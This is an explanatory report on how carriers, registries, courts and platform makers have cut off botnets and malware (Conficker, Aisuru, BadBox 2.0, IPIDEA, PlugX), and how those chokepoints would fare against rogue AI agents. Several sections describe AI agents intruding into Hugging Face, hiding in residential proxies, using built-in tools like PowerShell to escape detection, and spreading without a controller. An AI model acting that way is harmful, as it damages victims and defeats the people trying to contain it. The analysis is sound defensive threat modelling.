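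Carriers' incentives may be changing, because outgoing floods have begun to hurt their own paying customers. Dobbins told KrebsOnSecurity that many operators were learning this. A carrier that buys equipment to protect its own network will also protect people outside it, but it will probably buy only as much as its own network needs. If it has enough capacity to carry a flood, as Comcast said it did, it has little commercial reason to stop one.

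### Blocking the controllers

Carriers can also block a botnet's C2 servers. This requires far fewer blocks than capping each device, and null-routing a server used only for C2 harms no legitimate user. According to CyberScoop, Lumen blocked more than 550 C2 addresses linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf from early October 2025. Over four months, that is between four and five a day.

Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators restored service within hours. Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices by mid-October and kept growing, largely by spreading through residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. Aisuru's devices look up their C2 addresses in a domain-name record, so the operator can move the whole botnet to a new server by editing that record. Lumen's null routes also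 affect only traffic that crosses its own network. The null routes made the botnets harder to run and may have slowed their growth, but did not contain them.

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had infected more than three million devices, and that Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands. The department thanked 20 companies and other organizations, including Lumen, Cloudflare, Amazon and Google, for their help. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). CyberScoop's *Alleged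 leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* reported that he was awaiting extradition to the United States.

The effect of the March operation is unclear. Cloudflare stopped 130 attacks of more than 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The company suggests that the third-quarter drop may reflect the operation, but the number had risen sixfold in the quarter after it. Part of that rise may have come from other botnets or from reflection attacks.

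When American authorities shut down a botnet called Rapper Bot in August 2025, Aisuru's operators quickly took over many of its devices. Dobbins said that even a cleaned device generally gets infected again within minutes of going back online. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that several new botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading before the March operation, and Cloudflare was tracking further variants by the autumn.

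### Why volume limits miss a quiet intrusion

An AI agent breaking into a server may send less data than a person watching a film, so its traffic volume does not reveal it. Even the 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education, at an assumed two kilobytes each, average only about 37 kilobits per second over the day, less than a two-hundredth of the 10-megabit cap. A cap would also do little to prevent theft, since an intruder could copy a gigabyte of files through it in just over 13 minutes.

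Botnets can help such an agent hide. Aisuru's operators also rent out infected devices as residential proxies, and Dobbins lists AI-driven web scraping and testing stolen passwords among the uses of these botnets. If the agent used one of these proxies, the carrier would see only a household making a few encrypted web requests. A traffic limit low enough to hinder the agent would leave the household barely able to use the internet.

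A carrier could still block an agent's C2 server once another company had identified it. This would have helped little in July 2026, because one of the agents' C2 channels ran through the website of the victim, Hugging Face, and null-routing that address would have taken the site offline.

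## Conficker and later domain seizures: cutting software off from its controller

A null route blocks a botnet's controller on only one carrier's network. If infected machines find their controller by looking up a domain name, whoever controls the name can cut them off on every network. Defenders first did this on a large scale against Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008. Competing companies worked together for more than a year to keep its author from using those computers.

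The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report for the US Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group, and the core members helped write its recommendations. They had some reason to judge their own work kindly, but more than one insisted that the report shouldn't gloss over the failures.

### How Conficker found its controller

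Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. Many owners never installed the patch, and the security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. On a network that the research institute SRI International monitored for attacks, break-in attempts rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000.

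Once inside, the worm mostly spread and waited for instructions. Earlier botnets had looked for them at a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker used a **domain generation algorithm**, a calculation that turns the day's date into a list of random-looking names. Every infected machine worked out the same 250 names and tried them every three hours. The author could run the same calculation in advance, register one name and leave instructions there.

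Researchers reverse-engineered the worm and could soon calculate the lists too, which let defenders block the author's orders. But defenders could not use a name on the list to order the worm to delete itself, because Conficker accepted only files with a valid cryptographic signature, and presumably only its author had the key needed to sign them.

### Registering the names first

In late 2008, the security company FireEye had already tried registering the domain names of Srizbi, a spam botnet, before its operators could. This kept them out for about two weeks, but the operators regained control when FireEye could no longer afford the registrations.

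The early defence against Conficker was heading the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account by a security technologist at ICANN, describes how a company called Support Intelligence registered 500 domain names a day, largely at its own expense. That was enough to cover the lists of both early versions of the worm. On January 28, 2009, the company asked ICANN for help with the cost. A week later, ICANN, Microsoft, researchers, law enforcement and the main registries met in Atlanta and agreed to share the work.

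Researchers in the group analysed new versions of the worm and calculated the lists of domain names it would use. Verisign, Afilias and Neustar ran the registries for the five domain endings that the first version used, such as .com and .info, so they could block names without anyone having to buy them. ICANN waived its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Microsoft brought partners together, released a tool for removing the worm and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest. The second version also used China's .cn. The group had worried about getting China's cooperation, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday was over.

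The defenders pointed the domain names they registered at six sinkhole servers. When an infected computer tried one of these names, it reached a server that recorded its internet address and sent no instructions. A sinkhole cuts a machine off from its controller and reveals that it is infected, so its internet provider can warn the owner. A security company could use these records to sell services for removing the infection, and a criminal could use them to pick targets. The group stored the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which the competing firms accepted as neutral.

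When Microsoft announced the partnership on February 12, the group had secured every name for the next ten days.

### From 250 names a day to 50,000

The author responded within weeks. Starting April 1, a version that most researchers called Conficker C would generate 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com), most of them belonging to countries. Each machine would try 500 of these names, so the author now had to register more than one name to reach most machines quickly.

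The defenders' costs rose much faster than the author's. At an assumed price of $6 per domain name, buying 250 names costs $1,500 a day and buying 50,000 costs $300,000. The defenders would also miss more names. If they have a one in 10,000 chance of missing each name, they miss about one every 40 days at 250 names a day, and about five every day at 50,000.

A single missed name does less harm in the new version, though. Each machine has a 1% chance of trying any given name on a given day, so an author who registered five missed names would reach about 5% of the machines that day, and one who registered 100 would reach 63%. In the earlier versions, every machine tried the whole list, so one missed name could be enough to reach them all.

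The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of more than 100 countries to cooperate. ICANN had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. One registry accused it of making threats. Others would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay matters when the list changes daily. The vast majority eventually took part, but a few said their countries' rules did not allow it.

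Longer lists also matched more real websites by chance. One name on the list for March 13 belonged to Southwest Airlines, and the security company Sophos warned that millions of infected machines might overload the airline's site. Southwest pointed the name to a sinkhole. The group researched such matches before taking a name down, but it still shut a few legitimate sites by mistake. It seems to have restored them all promptly.

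The group made its worst mistakes with the older, shorter lists of domain names. On March 10 and 17, names it should have registered were still available, and infected machines used them to download Conficker C. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another. These downloads and an earlier wave of upgrades on March 5 moved nearly a million computers to the new version.

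According to the same report, the group blocked every name on April 1 and nothing happened, although some names may have stayed open because a few registries had declined to take part. A week later, Conficker's author reached the Conficker C machines anyway, through a peer-to-peer system that passed files directly between infected computers. The new files installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten people into paying. The 50,000 names may have been partly a distraction, as some members of the group suspected.

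### Control denied, machines still infected

All but one of the people interviewed considered the effort at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. There is good evidence that blocking kept the author from regaining control of the machines that still ran the early versions. The evidence that this prevented a disaster is weaker, because the author's plans are unknown. The publicity may have scared the author off, or there may never have been a bigger plan.

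The group did much less for the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million still had one of the early versions. Many ran pirated copies of Windows whose owners rarely installed updates. Nobody in the group had authority to delete the worm from strangers' computers, though courts have since allowed this in some cases. In 2019, about 500,000 computers were still infected, according to the Wikipedia article *Conficker worm*.

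The members most often said that if they did it again, they would prepare for a longer fight. They were volunteers, many with unrelated full-time jobs, and they burned out. Several thought that two or three paid staff might have caught the mistakes made in March. The members also wanted closer contact with internet providers, who could have told customers to clean their computers. One member described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", and the members wanted an official way to alert it.

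The group needed hundreds of people to cover so many countries, but it never solved the problems its size caused. By late March, at least 300 people were on its mailing list, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Splitting into smaller teams helped, though the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing.

ICANN later created a procedure that lets its contracted registries quickly get permission to depart from the usual rules in an emergency. This removes one cause of delay, but it does not solve what Piscitello sees as the basic weakness of blocking names in advance, which is that an attacker can lengthen the list more easily than defenders can keep up with it.

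### Microsoft's court-order method

A registry that has received a court order doesn't need persuading. In February 2010, Microsoft used a civil lawsuit to take down the domains of Waledac, another spam botnet. It describes this as its first coordinated disruption of the kind in Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, and it had brought 35 such cases by January 2026. They usually go as follows:

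1. Microsoft sues the operators, often as unnamed "John Does", and asks the court to keep the case secret for the time being. It has to show that they have harmed it or its customers. Its 2025 suit against a phishing service called RaccoonO365 made ten claims, among them computer fraud, racketeering, trademark infringement and trespass, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft DCU’s Takedown of RaccoonO365* (2025). The trademark claims were available because the service's fake login pages copied Microsoft's branding.
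2. A judge who has heard only Microsoft's side can issue a temporary restraining order. The operators get no warning, because they could otherwise move their machines to new names before the order took effect.
3. The order directs registries and registrars to disable the names or transfer them to Microsoft, which can point them at its sinkholes. American courts have a long reach here because Verisign, the .com registry, is an American company.
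4. The court then unseals the case. Microsoft notifies the operators by email and on a public website, and they can contest the order. If they do not, the court can extend it with an injunction and eventually enter judgment by default.

Botnet operators seldom appear in court. Those behind Necurs, which had infected over nine million computers, failed to appear, according to the judgment (*Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*). Microsoft had worked out Necurs's domain generation algorithm in 2020 and, with partners in 35 countries, blocked more than six million domain names that the botnet would later have used.

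The court stage can be quick. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a public notice in a case against two linked malware operations, lists each filing. Microsoft sued on June 10, 2026, and the judge granted the restraining order the next day. Public notice followed on June 24 and the injunction on July 7. The investigation before the suit takes much longer in most cases. In some cases the court has appointed a monitor so that Microsoft can seize new domain names as the operators register them, without starting a new case.

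### The No-IP seizure of 2014

The weak point of this procedure is that the judge hears only one side. Botnet operators rarely go to court to object, but an innocent company may lose its business before it knows about the case.

No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives customers a domain name that keeps working when their home internet address changes. People use these names to reach security cameras, game servers and small websites. Criminals also used them to control two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. On June 19, 2014, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 of No-IP's domains. The court agreed on June 26, and Microsoft took over the domains on June 30 without warning Vitalwerks.

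Microsoft had identified about 18,000 malicious names under those domains. It planned to send lookups for these to a sinkhole and answer all others normally. But the seizure sent every lookup for the 23 domains through Microsoft's servers, and many legitimate ones failed. No-IP said that about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, which would be more than 200 legitimate names for each malicious one.

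Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had restored service by the next morning. No-IP disputed this and had its domains back by July 3. The two companies settled within days, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. Microsoft had argued that No-IP did too little about abuse. No-IP replied that it would have blocked the malicious names itself if Microsoft had sent it a list, which would have been more precise and faster than 11 days in court. In its history of these operations, Microsoft counts the case as a success and does not mention the outage.

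Filtering a shared domain can work. In 2012, Microsoft acted against Nitol, a botnet that used more than 70,000 names under 3322.org, a Chinese service similar to No-IP. Microsoft blocked 609 million connections from 7.6 million IP addresses in 16 days, and the service's operator then agreed in a settlement to help. The No-IP case shows only that, before a domain shared by millions of people is taken over, the new owner needs servers that can handle all its traffic, and a court should ask whether the current owner could remove the harmful names instead.

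### RaccoonO365 and RedVDS

More recent cases have mostly targeted businesses that sell tools to other criminals. RaccoonO365 rented out kits for stealing Microsoft 365 passwords, starting at $355 for 30 days. Microsoft (2025) reports that customers had used the kits to steal at least 5,000 sets of login details in 94 countries since July 2024. The company seized 338 of the service's websites under a New York court order.

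Seizing domain names was only part of the operation, because RaccoonO365 had hidden its servers behind Cloudflare. Its operators used free accounts to run small programs on Cloudflare's network. These programs turned away security researchers and passed victims on to the fake login pages. Cloudflare (2025) had been blocking RaccoonO365's domains one at a time as complaints came in. It then used sign-up patterns to find the operators' other accounts. From September 2 to 4, 2025, days after Microsoft filed suit in late August, Cloudflare blocked the domains, put up warning pages, shut down the programs and suspended the accounts.

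The operators tried to rebuild elsewhere, as Microsoft had expected. On September 5 they told subscribers that the shutdown was a planned "rebirth" of the service. A Security Boulevard writer contacted the administrator and reported that by September 22 he was again offering to send phishing messages, at a price of $1,000 for 50,000. The business seems to have lost its infrastructure and some of its customers because of the seizure, and arrests in Nigeria in December may have done more lasting damage.

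RedVDS rented out virtual computers for as little as $24 a month. In one month, more than 2,600 of them sent Microsoft's customers an average of a million phishing messages a day, according to Microsoft (2026). Some RedVDS customers also used AI tools to choose targets and imitate voices, but people ran the frauds. On January 14, 2026, Microsoft announced legal action in the United States and, for the first time, in Britain. It seized the two domains that hosted RedVDS's marketplace and customer portal. Seizing a portal stops customers from ordering or managing machines through it, but machines that are already running can continue until their host disconnects them. German authorities and Europol therefore also worked with Microsoft against the servers and payment networks.

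The table compares these cases with No-IP, the Amadey and StealC operation, and an action against Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* dates the Lumma filing to May 13, 2025.

| Case | What Microsoft seized or disrupted | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-IP, June 2014 | 23 domains | 11 days from request to seizure | Mass outage; domains returned within days |
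| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | 8 days from suit to announcement | Microsoft continues to seize new infrastructure |
| RaccoonO365, September 2025 | 338 domains | Roughly 1 to 2 weeks from suit to Cloudflare's action | Sales resumed within weeks; arrests in December |
| RedVDS, January 2026 | 2 domains | Microsoft gave no filing date | Marketplace and portal offline |
| Amadey and StealC, June 2026 | More than 200 C2 servers | 1 day from suit to order, 14 to public notice | Injunction on July 7 |

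Even a court process that takes one day is slow compared with an AI-driven attack. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Seizures work better against services and botnets that operate for months than against a single intrusion.

### Software that no seized name can stop

Domain seizure works only if the software depends on a name that defenders can take without cutting off too many other people. Peer-to-peer control removes most of that dependence. Each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes instructions along, so there is no central server to disconnect. Defenders can still pose as infected machines and fill the others' lists with their own addresses. In 2014, police forces and companies disrupted GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet of more than a million computers, by seizing its domains and redirecting its machines at the same time.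 The operators of another, ZeroAccess, gave up after Microsoft and European police kept tracing their new addresses. But such operations require detailed knowledge of each botnet, and Conficker's author needed only one open route to the infected machines.

Command and control that runs through a legitimate service is harder to seize without disrupting innocent users, as the No-IP seizure did. By the summer of 2025, RaccoonO365's kits were sending stolen passwords through Telegram, a messaging service with hundreds of millions of users. No court would sensibly hand over Telegram's domain to stop them. The service's own staff have to find and close the accounts, as Cloudflare did on its network and as Hugging Face could have done with the dataset that carried the agents' commands.

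An agent that carries its own model may have no controller, because it can choose its next step on the infected machine. Defenders would then have no domain names to register. Even without a controller, such an agent could keep spreading, as Conficker did. In May 2009, when Conficker's author could no longer reach most of the infected machines, the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before. Without orders, Conficker could do little more than spread, but an AI agent could also search each machine and decide what to steal or damage.

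Whoever released such an agent would probably still want something back, such as stolen files or money, and would need an address to receive it. Seizing that address could make the attack unprofitable without stopping it. A rogue agent that reports to nobody would have no such address to seize. Defenders would also lose the list of infected machines that a sinkhole provides, and would have to find each one by its effects on neighbouring machines.

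## Removing rogue software from devices: what operating-system makers can do

Deleting rogue software from an infected machine stops it even if the software has no controller. The operating-system maker is often the only company that can do this on millions of devices at once. Google used this power against two networks of hijacked devices, BadBox 2.0 in 2025 and IPIDEA in January 2026, with very different reach.

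Both networks sold access to residential proxies, devices such as phones and TV boxes that pass strangers' traffic through a home internet connection. Customers can pick a proxy's country or even its city. Some owners agree to share their connection in return for a small payment, but many don't know it is being shared, according to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). Lumen found the working files of a card thief in Vietnam who checked that each proxy was in the same American state as the stolen card's owner.

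### BadBox 2.0 and the Android devices Google doesn't control

HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (March 2025) estimated that BadBox 2.0 had infected more than a million devices. They were cheap TV boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems, all made in China, and more than a third of those observed were in Brazil. Some came with a back door already installed, and others downloaded it when their owners first switched them on. More than 200 apps on unofficial app stores also contained the back door. It let the operators install any program they liked, and one of its files existed only to prevent the back door's removal.

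All the infected devices ran the Android Open Source Project, the free version of Android that any manufacturer can use without Google's approval. They had not passed Google's certification tests, so they lacked Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on certified devices. Google updated Play Protect to block apps that behaved like BadBox, which protected people with certified phones but did not remove the malware from the infected devices.

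Google and its partners therefore had to disrupt the botnet from outside the devices. Google closed the operators' advertising accounts, and HUMAN blocked their fake ad traffic until they gave up that part of the business. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, pointed several of the botnet's domains to sinkholes. By late March, nearly 500,000 devices were contacting the sinkholes instead of the criminals' servers, according to HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025). HUMAN Security's *HUMAN, FBI, and Partners Take Action Against BADBOX 2.0* (2025) reported that the number had passed a million by June.

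The sinkholes had caught about as many devices as HUMAN first estimated were in the whole botnet. But in July, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the total at over ten million. If that figure is right, the sinkholes had caught only about a tenth of the devices.

Google had also gone to court, and a judge granted a temporary restraining order on May 30. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its *Preliminary Injunction Order* on June 27. It gave domain registries three business days to start moving the botnet's domains to Google's control, or five if a registrar did not help. The instruction to hosting companies was weaker, as Google could serve them the order with a request to make their best efforts to block the botnet's traffic and shut down its servers, without warning the operators.

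None of this removed the back door. According to Krebs on Security, the operators of the Kimwolf botnet shared a screenshot in January 2026 suggesting that they had broken into BadBox 2.0's control panel. The FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind BadBox at the time. An owner who learns of the infection may not be able to fix it. The FBI warns that factory-installed malware can survive a reset and that the owner may have to reinstall the operating system, which few people will do for a cheap TV box.

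### IPIDEA lost millions of devices and recovered in five months

Google had more power over IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy network, because much of its software came inside ordinary apps. IPIDEA paid developers for each download of an app that included its code. *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google found more than 600 such Android apps and 3,000 Windows programs. According to SecurityWeek, IPIDEA also ran its own virtual private network (VPN) apps, which hid users' traffic as advertised but also enrolled their devices as proxies.

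In late January 2026, Google obtained court orders against the domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and sell its service. Play Protect began warning owners about apps with IPIDEA code, removing those apps and blocking new installations, according to Google's *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026). Google gave its analysis to other platform companies so they could act on their own systems. Cloudflare disrupted lookups of IPIDEA's domains, while Lumen and Spur, a proxy-tracking company, helped determine the network's size.

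Lumen saw about 8.5 million devices a day connect to IPIDEA's servers before the action and about five million just after it, a drop of roughly 40%, according to CyberScoop's *Google's disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Uren, had reported that Google's measures would disconnect more than nine million Android devices. That looks too high, because Lumen put the size of the network at 10 to 11 million, so if five million were still connected, at most six million had been disconnected. Some removals may have come later, but Lumen's figures for the following months show a smaller loss.

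In those months, IPIDEA had about 25% fewer devices than before and carried a third less traffic. It set up new servers in late March, moved its devices to them by mid-May, and passed its old size in early July. It had about ten million addresses that month, according to CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*. Ryan English, an engineer at Lumen, said his team had seen other botnets rebuild, but added, "we haven't seen anybody do it that fast".

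IPIDEA could keep serving customers partly because proxy companies resell one another's devices. Play Protect blocks known IPIDEA apps on certified phones, so the new devices probably included many uncertified ones and others with disguised apps. About a month after Google's action, a competitor, G3Proxy, responded by moving most of its control servers from the United States to China, where an American court order has little effect.

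On July 2, Google acted against NetNut, another large network and one of IPIDEA's suppliers. Google (2026) estimated that NetNut had at least two million devices. Google closed the Google accounts that NetNut used for command and control, and Play Protect disabled apps containing NetNut's code. Google concluded that it must target several connected networks together, because an operator that loses devices starts buying from competitors.

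### How a platform stops a program

An operating-system maker has several ways to stop harmful software.

1. **Signature checks** happen before software runs. The developer signs the program with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the developer's name. The operating system checks both. If someone has altered the program since the developer signed it, the check fails.
2. **Revocation** cancels the certificate, which can stop every program that depends on it. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had misused to give the public a data-collecting app. The apps that Facebook's employees used at work stopped too, because they had the same certificate. Revocation can also happen by mistake. In October 2020, an error at HP cancelled the credentials of some of its older Mac printer software, and Macs began warning their owners that it was harmful.
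3. **Malware lists** catch programs that have no signature or a stolen one. The maker's researchers record a harmful file's digital fingerprint or a distinctive piece of its code, and devices download the new list in the background. A fingerprint matches only that exact file. A piece of code can match many variants, but it may also turn up in a harmless program.
4. **Remote removal** deals with software that is already installed. Play Protect scans each device daily, about 200 billion apps in all, according to Google's *On-device protections*. It deletes the most harmful apps and disables less serious ones. The owner keeps a disabled app's data and can switch the app back on.
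5. **Forced updates** repair the flaw that let the software in. They take the longest to prepare, because a bad repair can break the device, and they often need a restart. They also do nothing for owners who never install them, like many of Conficker's victims.

| System | Before a program runs | Revocation | Malware lists and removal | Updates | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Warnings about unfamiliar downloads; strict signature rules for drivers | Certificate issuers revoke certificates; Microsoft can block harmful drivers | Microsoft Defender gets new lists several times a day and removes matches | Automatic for most homes; companies set their own schedule | Most unsigned programs can still run |
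| macOS | Apple scans apps from outside its store and approves them | Apple cancels the developer's certificate or the approval | XProtect, Apple's built-in scanner, finds and removes known malware | Owners can delay system updates; malware lists update separately | Owners can override warnings |
| iOS | Only code with a signature that Apple accepts | Apple cancels the certificate | Apple can withdraw an app from its store and disable installed copies | Apple supplies all supported iPhones directly | Attacks through unknown flaws |
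| Certified Android | Play Protect checks apps from any source | Google can block an app or a developer | Play Protect disables or removes apps | Google updates some parts; phone makers supply much of the rest | Old phones without updates |
| Linux | Each distributor signs its own packages | Each distributor replaces its own keys | No common list or removal system | Some distributors install security repairs automatically | No company controls all machines |

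Apple has the most control over an iPhone because it makes the device, the operating system and the rules for apps. Microsoft has to allow for decades of older Windows software that many businesses still need. Stricter rules on Windows would block more malicious programs, but they would also block a factory's control program whose developer went out of business years ago.

No company can remove rogue software from all Linux devices. In March 2024, a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Each affected distributor had to withdraw the bad version and send its users a safe one. The back door had not yet reached most of the stable Linux versions that companies run on their servers. If it had, some administrators would have installed the replacement within hours, but others might never have installed it.

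### Android developer verification

Google is adding an identity check for developers to Android. Since September 30, 2026, certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have blocked the normal installation of apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, unless a verified developer has registered the app. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the check will start to spread to all countries in January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps. Google says already registered apps account for more than 99% of Android installations.

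*Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how device owners can still install unregistered apps. The owner turns on an option in the developer settings, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow such apps for seven days or permanently. The delay is meant to defeat scammers who pressure someone over the phone to install an app immediately. Owners who install an app from a connected computer with Android's developer tools don't have to wait.

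Critics object that people should not need Google's permission to share software for devices they own. The 24-hour process gives users an opt-out, although the campaign Keep Android Open warns that Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out". The process is inconvenient, and a small open-source project may lose most of its users if they have to go through it. In an Android Authority poll cited by Keverenge, 82% of respondents called Google's approach overkill or said that it made Android less open. Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are not typical phone owners, but they are more likely to install apps from outside the main stores. Google offers students and hobbyists accounts that require no fee or government ID check and can share apps with up to 50 devices.

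Verification would not have stopped BadBox 2.0, because the rule applies only to certified devices. Such devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by the open-source app store F-Droid cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). Verification might have helped more against IPIDEA. A verified developer can still take money to include proxy code, but Google could then check and block all of that developer's apps. A banned developer would need a new identity to return, which is harder to get than a new app name.

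### Agents that use the tools already on a machine

These controls all depend on finding a harmful program, but an AI agent may not need to install one. An agent with a stolen administrator password can run on a server elsewhere, log in to a company's Windows machine, and search files, create accounts and copy data using PowerShell, a command tool that comes with Windows. On Linux it can use similar tools that come with the system.

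PowerShell passes the signature check because Microsoft signed it, and Microsoft could not revoke that signature without also blocking the administrators who rely on it. An agent that works through PowerShell may leave no new file to match against a malware list or delete, and patching a flaw does not help against a stolen password. If the agent needs a small program, it can write a different one for each machine, so a fingerprint taken from one victim will not match the next. An AI worm that carries its own model would at least leave large files to look for.

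Blocking the software that runs agents would not work much better. Programmers use Claude Code for ordinary work, so blocking it would disrupt that work, and anyone can alter an open-source program such as Cairn so that it no longer matches a blocklist. A code signature shows who made a program but not who is using it or what for.

Operating systems can also help detect rogue software by its behaviour. Windows lets antivirus software read many scripts just before they run, after any obfuscation has been removed. The antivirus software can then stop a suspicious sequence of actions, such as a text document opening a command tool and downloading a file. But an administrator copying a database to a new server may enter the same commands as a thief, so a strict rule would interrupt legitimate work.

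A machine's owner knows more than the operating-system maker about what is normal on it. A shop can set its cash registers to run only three approved programs, which would leave an intruder with few tools. That won't work on a programmer's laptop, which runs new code all day. For such machines, it is more useful to limit what each account can reach and to cancel stolen passwords and tokens quickly, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

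### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

An update channel that can repair millions of machines within minutes can also break them. CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software protects computers in airlines, hospitals and banks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent Windows machines a small file with new rules for detecting attacks. One rule used 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have.

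An ordinary program that does this usually crashes without crashing the whole computer, but part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed. Falcon also loads at startup, so many machines crashed again after every restart. CrowdStrike's automatic check had missed the error, and the company had sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few machines first.

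CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, Microsoft estimated. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran essential services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that crashed before they could receive the correction. Someone had to start many of these machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its 48-digit recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were working again by July 25 and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the crash.

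Microsoft has since made three main changes:

- It now requires security companies in its partner program to test updates and send them out in stages, so that they can stop when the first machines fail.
- It is developing a way for security software to work outside the kernel, and gave partners a test version in July 2025. A similar error would then be more likely to crash only the security program.
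- In August 2025, it released a recovery feature for Windows 11. If a computer repeatedly fails to start, it can connect to Microsoft from a separate recovery system and download a repair.

Sending an update to a few machines first limits the damage if it is faulty, but delays protection for the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, the file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. In an emergency, the other 99% would go without the update for that hour. That delay seems acceptable against an intrusion that takes many hours, like the one at Hugging Face, but a shorter test might be better against software that spreads to thousands of machines an hour.

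An attacker can also deliberately misuse such a channel. On January 20, 2026, someone broke into the update system of the antivirus maker eScan and used it to send malware to customers for about an hour, according to Uren. The same could happen to a removal system, and an attacker who took it over might be able to make a million devices delete the wrong program. Signing updates is not enough if the attacker can get into the signing system, so a maker needs to limit how many devices one order can reach before a second person approves it.

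### When the FBI deletes malware from private computers

American courts have, in particular cases, authorized the FBI to remove malware from other people's computers, an authority the Conficker Working Group lacked. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used this version for years.

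The French security company Sekoia made the operation possible. Infected machines contacted a fixed internet address, and in September 2023 Sekoia got control of that address for $7. It also found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French authorities led an international operation to use the command, and the FBI handled the American machines in these steps:

1. The FBI tested the command and concluded that it would not affect other functions of the computer or collect its contents.
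2. From August 2024, it obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the last of which expired on January 3, 2025.
3. When an infected American machine contacted the server, the server sent the deletion command.
4. PlugX deleted its files and the settings that started it with Windows, then stopped running and removed itself.
5. The FBI told the owners afterwards through their internet providers.

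The legal basis for removal is a warrant to search and seize property, where the malware is the property seized. Since 2016, a federal rule has let one judge approve such a warrant for hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before then, investigators might have needed a separate warrant in each district.

The main objection is that the FBI changed something on people's private computers without their consent. The owners learned of it only later, if the notice reached them at all, and nobody represented them before the judge. Phone owners, by contrast, have at least accepted Google's terms and can turn Play Protect off. The FBI's defenders reply that investigators could not have asked the owners, because they knew only the machines' internet addresses. Most owners had no idea that their computers were infected, and a foreign intelligence service already had access to their files.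 The defenders argue that waiting for consent would mostly have left the hackers in control.

Critics also worry that these commands could damage computers and that court approval could lead to broader powers. The FBI can test a command on its own computers, but it can't test every old machine in a clinic or a factory. Once courts accept that the police may delete a hostile program, a later request might cover software that is merely unwanted, or let investigators search the machine while they have access. The PlugX operation was fairly modest in scope because it used only a command that the malware already contained. Public reports of how many machines a command damaged would make it easier to check assurances that it was safe.

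Deleted malware may return. PlugX spread through USB drives, and the deletion command did not clean unplugged drives. Sekoia had also worked out how to clean connected drives, but this would have been more intrusive because it meant sending new code to each machine and accessing the owner's storage. In 2021, the FBI removed back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers but did not fix the flaws the hackers had used to get in.

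An AI agent is unlikely to come with a deletion command. To remove one from people's computers, the FBI would probably have to write its own program and run it there, and the agent might have left different files on each machine. This would raise the risk of damage and make it harder for a judge to set limits in advance. The nine PlugX warrants covered about five months, which was acceptable only because the malware had already been on some machines for years.

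## Self-replicating AI in experiments: would the chokepoints hold?

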